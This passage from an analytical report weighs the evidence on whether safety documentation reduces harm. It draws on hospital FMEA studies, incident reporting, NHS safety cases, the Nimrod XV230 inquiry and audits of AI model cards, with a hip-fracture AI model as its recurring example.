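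The AI in these experiments was also wrong unusually often, 27 per cent of the time in Cabrera and colleagues' study and about half the time on Bo and colleagues' logic questions. Users of a more accurate system would have fewer chances to see a description proved right, and might stop paying attention to it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that controlled studies often use written cases or image-reading tasks, which end before anything can happen to a patient. Some studies measure only intentions. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, and their main outcome was whether people intended to ask such questions.

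### What this means for the ranking of warnings

The experiments broadly support the low rank that ISO 14971 gives to warnings. General warnings had no detectable effect on the medical students and helped on only one of Bo and colleagues' two tasks. Specific descriptions did better on some tasks, but mainly when software displayed them at the right moment or people had just practised using them. But none of the experiments compared a warning with a design change for the same failure, so they don't show how much less effective warnings are.

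A hospital that relies on a notice should test it as it would any other control. Several months after training, it could ask doctors to read old X-rays with the model's answers, including abnormal hips that the model had wrongly cleared. The share of those hips that doctors sent to a radiologist would be a better basis for estimating the residual risk in the file than proof that everyone had read the notice.

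## Whether safety documentation has reduced harm

The experiments on warnings measured whether people gave better answers. Organisations pay for failure-mode files so that fewer people get hurt, but researchers have seldom measured that outcome directly. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, and much of it covers only intermediate results, such as a lower risk score or a changed procedure.

### FMEA in hospitals: lower scores and fewer errors

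Many hospital teams judge an FMEA by comparing their own risk scores from before and after they introduce controls. *Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs* describes a unit that prepares cancer medicines, where the score for contamination fell from 27 to 4 in three months and the score for inaccurate doses fell from 24 to 3. The controls were sensible and included training in sterile handling and a formal check by a second person. But the same nurses gave both sets of scores, and they knew what had changed in between. Someone who has just started double-checking every dose will naturally rate a wrong dose as less likely, so the score can fall without anyone counting wrong doses.

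In some before-and-after comparisons, the second hazard score is only a forecast. In *Risks in Antibiotic Substitution Following Medicine Shortage*, teams at six European hospitals analysed what could go wrong when a shortage forces staff to replace one antibiotic with another. Their hazard scores fell significantly when they rescored the risks, but they had only proposed the corrective actions. The statistical test therefore shows only that the teams consistently expected an improvement.

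*Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* reviewed 18 studies from hospital care for children and adolescents. Ten evaluated the improvements that followed, mainly through audits, and one used the number and type of incident reports. Several recalculated risk priority numbers, in one case by assuming that the countermeasures were already in place. The review describes the studies as showing that FMEA is effective, which overstates the evidence. Audits are better evidence than recalculated scores because somebody checks what staff do, but finding that staff follow a new procedure doesn't show that the procedure prevents injuries.

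The best results come from studies that counted errors. *Impact of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)* reviewed research on electronic prescribing for chemotherapy. In four of the studies, hospitals combined electronic prescribing with FMEA or its healthcare version, and medication errors fell. However, electronic prescribing can prevent errors on its own, for example by eliminating illegible handwriting. One of the four hospitals also added alerts for patients with kidney or liver problems, and another used a system for auditing prescriptions. The FMEA may have helped the teams choose these controls, but the studies can't separate its effect from the software's.

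Fewer errors also don't necessarily mean fewer injuries. In a study by Markert and colleagues, covered in the same review, chemotherapy prescribing errors fell from 8.5 to 7.4 per cent after the hospital introduced electronic prescribing. The rate of serious adverse events hardly changed, going from 7.5 to 7.4 per cent per patient per year. A specialist centre at the hospital stopped 99.92 per cent of errors from reaching patients, so errors could account for little of the harm, and chemotherapy also causes serious harm at the correct dose.

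### Incident reporting

Reviews of incident reporting similarly find that hospitals change their procedures, but that it is unclear whether patients benefit. In *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) found 43 studies from 1999 to early 2014. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reviewing patients' notes, and gave no strong evidence that reporting works better. The other 35 examined the effects of reporting and found that some hospitals had changed their procedures because of reports, but gave little evidence that patients had better outcomes or that managers changed the underlying conditions that produce errors.

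The evidence of benefit is weak, but it doesn't show that reporting has no benefit. Stavropoulou and colleagues think reporting could work better if hospitals clearly defined what counts as an incident, let clinical teams run the system and made it part of a wider safety programme.

Later work suggests that many incident reports lead to no change. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* describes the effect of reporting on practice as often minor, and cites a study in which only 3 per cent of reports included written recommendations for preventing a recurrence. Some of the others may have needed none, but a safety file can't improve unless someone draws conclusions from the reports. In mental healthcare, according to *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, researchers have done little to test whether investigating an incident leads to improvements that reduce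 harm. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* examines how staff report incidents and what discourages them, but not whether reporting makes births safer.

*Systems Thinking in Mental Health Patient Safety* cites before-and-after analyses that linked lower suicide rates among patients to service changes, such as staff training and new guidance, and to organisational factors, including incident reporting. Teams can't improve their suicide rate by giving themselves a better score. But a service whose staff report many incidents may also have better managers and adopt new guidance sooner. High reporting could therefore be a sign of a well-run service rather than the reason fewer of its patients die.

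### Safety cases in NHS hospitals

The most detailed evaluation of safety cases in healthcare covers Safer Clinical Systems, a programme that ran at nine NHS hospitals between 2011 and 2016. Each team chose part of its hospital's work, such as prescribing for emergency admissions, and wrote a safety case for it. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) analyses 143 interviews and the teams' 13 safety cases.

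Staff found the analysis for the 13 safety cases useful, and one said they had worked in the hospital for years without realising what some colleagues did. The typical case listed 22 hazards and ran to 43 pages with its appendices, though the longest ran to 360. No team could claim unambiguously, and with strong evidence, that the work was safe. One team listed 99 ways care could fail and concluded that the hospital needed a radical redesign. That team arguably used its safety case well, because a safety case has little value if it can only be used to show that a system is safe.

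Fixing the hazards was harder than finding them. Many came from staff shortages or incompatible computer systems, which the teams could not change and senior managers often couldn't either. Teams often relied on training and new procedures, which are among the weaker types of control, and no regulator required them to do more. Similarly, a hospital could document a flaw in a supplier's model thoroughly but have no power to retrain the model.

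Liberati and colleagues could not establish whether the safety cases made patients safer, partly because the outcome data were poor. Some teams claimed improvements that statistical analysis did not support. *A mixed-methods study of challenges experienced by clinical teams in measuring improvement* (Woodcock, Liberati and Dixon-Woods, 2019) explains why the data were poor. In the main phase, the programme gave teams about one day of training on measurement. One team had only a month of data from before its changes, another did not define a "complete" drug chart, and a third discovered that its hospital had been calculating readmissions incorrectly. Some teams did better, including one that cut back an overambitious plan and then collected regular data. A hospital that wants to know whether its file works should define the outcome and start measuring it before anyone writes the file.

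Even good data would not have isolated the effect of the document. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* reports that the programme also included detailed task analysis, FMEA, new risk controls and repeated cycles of improvement.

The evidence from other industries is no stronger. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main evaluation they found relies on published literature and on interviews in which people assessed their own practice. Their conclusion is significant because Habli supports the method. In *Changing the patient safety mindset*, Sujan and Habli (2023) argue that safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety work.

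### A safety case that missed the danger

Critics worry that bad safety documentation can be worse than none, because people stop looking for risks they believe have been dealt with. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before.

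The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry for the British government, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a failure at every stage. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified" without telling its customer. The fire hazard was both, and the Ministry of Defence's project team later rated it "tolerable". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

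The file therefore contained a warning. Anyone who read it carefully would have seen that the fire hazard had not been assessed, but the people responsible for checking the file did not read it carefully.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod base had no part in writing the safety case and that very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. The table below gives six of them and shows how each could appear in the file for the hip fracture model.

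| Fault in military safety cases | Illustrative equivalent for the hip fracture model |
|---|---|
| Operators and maintainers contribute little | No radiographer or emergency doctor helped to write the file |
| Minor hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones | Waiting for a radiologist takes up as much space as missed fractures |
| The case describes the aircraft as designed and ignores its age | The file describes the original test images, although the hospital has since replaced its X-ray machines |
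| Auditors check the process and not the substance | An auditor confirms that every field has an entry, but nobody tests the controls |
| The authors set out to show that the aircraft is safe | The file quotes the excellent AUC, and nobody looks for missed fractures |
| The document stays on a shelf | Doctors on the night shift cannot open the file |

Supporters of safety cases reply that the review condemned a badly made case, not the practice. The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It recommended keeping safety cases, as long as the ministry made them shorter, wrote them in-house and gave front-line staff a major role. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In the speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable". British military rules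 still require a safety case for every aircraft on the military register, according to the manual *MASSC Issue 3*.

The reply is right about the recommendation but understates the criticism. The executive summary describes the ministry's whole safety case regime, not just one document, as "ineffective and wasteful". Haddon-Cave also noted that an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had found similar faults: too much bureaucracy, too much reliance on consultants, and audits that followed the paperwork. These faults seem to develop easily when an organisation writes a file mainly to satisfy a requirement.

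The inquiry's judgment that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft is plausible, since the hazard was already on the list, but it was made after the fire's starting point was known. One accident can't show how often safety cases mislead people, or how many accidents other safety cases have prevented.

### Documentation of AI models

For AI, the available audits measure whether developers document their models at all. Two of them examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) counted 55,280 models there in July 2022, of which 21,902, or 40 per cent, had a model card with any text in it. The cards it examined more closely contained few caveats or recommendations. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards and found a limitations section in only 17.4 per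 cent. If that share had applied in 2022, only about 7 per cent of all models would have had such a section.

These figures are old, and they probably overstate the problem for models in serious use, because anyone can upload an experiment to Hugging Face. A card can also mention limitations under another heading. But a section called "Limitations" may contain only a general remark about imperfect data, which wouldn't help a hospital write a record.

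*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores large developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changing the companies or questions can also move the average, so the size of the fall is only a rough guide to how much disclosure declined. The scores predate California's SB 53.

The companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but the index found them weaker on describing their methods, involving outsiders, making results reproducible and reporting whether test questions had appeared in the training data. The last omission matters for a failure-mode file because a hospital that estimates P1 from test questions that were in the model's training data will underestimate the risk.

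None of these audits links documentation to the number of incidents. *What's documented in AI?* examines whether model cards affect how much people use a model, which isn't a measure of harm. It is unclear whether anyone has compared incidents among well-documented and poorly documented models. If developers document their most popular models more thoroughly, a simple comparison could make documentation appear to increase danger, because those models have more users and so more incidents.

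### Why the effect is hard to measure

A company that starts keeping a safety file usually also tests its product more and appoints someone to be responsible for safety. It knows, too, that a court may one day read the file. If injuries then fall, the file or any of these other changes could be the reason. A regulator deciding whether to require all of them together may not need to know which one works, but a hospital that already tests its models does need to know before it decides whether to add a file.

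Timing can also create a false improvement, because hospitals often start a safety project after a bad period. Suppose a ward averages four medication injuries a month and starts writing its file after a month with seven. The next month will probably bring fewer than seven even if the file changes nothing. A team with only one month of earlier data could not tell this drop from a real improvement.

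Even a large effect can be hard to detect, because nobody can count the injuries that a control prevented. Take the illustrative head-scan hospital with 10 harms in 20,000 scans a year, and suppose its file leads to controls that halve this to 5. Researchers compare one year before with one year after at several such hospitals. If each hospital expects a harms in the first year and b in the second, the number of hospitals they need for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result is roughly

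7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

With 10 harms per hospital in the first year and 5 in the second, this gives 7.84 × 15 / 25, or about 5 hospitals. That is feasible, but someone must follow up every patient. If the researchers instead rely on incident reports that capture 5 per cent of harms, they can expect only 0.5 reports per hospital in the first year and 0.25 in the second, and would need 7.84 × 0.75 / 0.0625, or about 94 hospitals.

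The file could also make staff better at recognising the failure. If harms fall from 10 in the first year to 5 in the second, but staff report 10 per cent of them instead of 5 per cent, the expected number of reports stays at 0.5. The reports would then show no improvement, however many hospitals were studied, although the harm had halved. A study should therefore measure harm independently of the file, for example by having reviewers read a random sample of patients' notes from both years. It should also record the number of scans in each year.

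A hospital group could go further and introduce its files at different sites in random order. Each month, it could compare the sites that have a file with those still waiting. To isolate the file's effect, the group would need to give the waiting sites the same testing and safety staff. Habli and colleagues are pessimistic about controlled comparisons in engineering, because a single safety programme is expensive and managers are unlikely to pay for a second one. A comparison would be more feasible for a group installing the same AI product at ten hospitals, since it has to do the work at each site anyway.

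Habli and colleagues also argue that safety documentation should be compared with other uses of the same money and effort. For example, if a safety file prevents two injuries a year but the same staff could prevent six by rereading scans, their time would be better spent on the scans.

### Time, money and delay

The costs of safety documentation are easier to observe than its effect on harm. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that incident reporting in the NHS cost as much as employing 1,184 people full-time to fill in the forms. Staff in England submitted 612,414 reports in the six months to March 2012, and about 1 per cent concerned severe harm or death. Reports of minor events can reveal a hazard early, but only if someone has time to analyse them.

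The first Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts consultants' fees for the second at more than £3 million and adds that the first had diverted resources from managing safety. These sums show that a large budget doesn't guarantee a useful file, but they are not a guide to what a hospital would pay, because military aircraft are far more complex than most AI products.

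In the NHS programme, some senior managers feared that a safety case would draw money towards whichever hazard happened to be documented. One warned of a "spurious diversion of money" to a problem that was not causing harm, while patients were getting hurt elsewhere. Another pointed out that a hospital could write hundreds of safety cases and that nobody would read them. These concerns are a good reason to start with files for the systems that could do the most damage, and to keep the files short.

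The delay caused by updating documentation can do more harm than the paperwork itself. Suppose a hospital uses the hip fracture model on 4,000 hips a year and gets the same results as Stanford. The lower threshold that the researchers tried would cut missed fractures from about 140 a year to about 15. If the hospital spends three months updating and reviewing its file before making the change, about 31 more patients will have a missed fracture in the meantime. The review is still useful because the lower threshold would also cause roughly 420 false alarms a year, and staff need to be ready for them. The hospital could avoid most of the harm from the delay by having a radiologist read every hip promptly until the review is finished.
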